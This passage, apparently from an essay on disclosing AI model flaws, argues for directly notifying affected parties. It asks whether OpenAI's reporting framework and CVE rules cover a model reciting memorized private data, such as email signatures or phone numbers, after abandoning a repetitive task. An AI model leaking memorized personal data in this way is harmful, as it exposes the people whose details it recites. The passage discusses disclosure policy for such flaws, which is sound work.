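An embargo has little purpose when the vendor finds the flaw, since the vendor already knows about it. Other people may still need to hear about it quickly, and a public report several months later is no substitute for telling them directly. For example, the owner of a leaked API key should replace it, and the operator of a wiki may want to remove thousands of posts.

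The framework might not cover memorized text. OpenAI describes the first six reports as about "unexpected or concerning model behavior", and a chatbot that abandons a repetitive task to recite someone's email signature would fit that description. But the behaviors Kovacs lists are actions, such as using keys and uploading files. If OpenAI's staff found that an unreleased model could recite thousands of phone numbers, they might treat this as a privacy problem to reduce before release. CVE rules would not call for a record either, because the model would not yet be publicly available.
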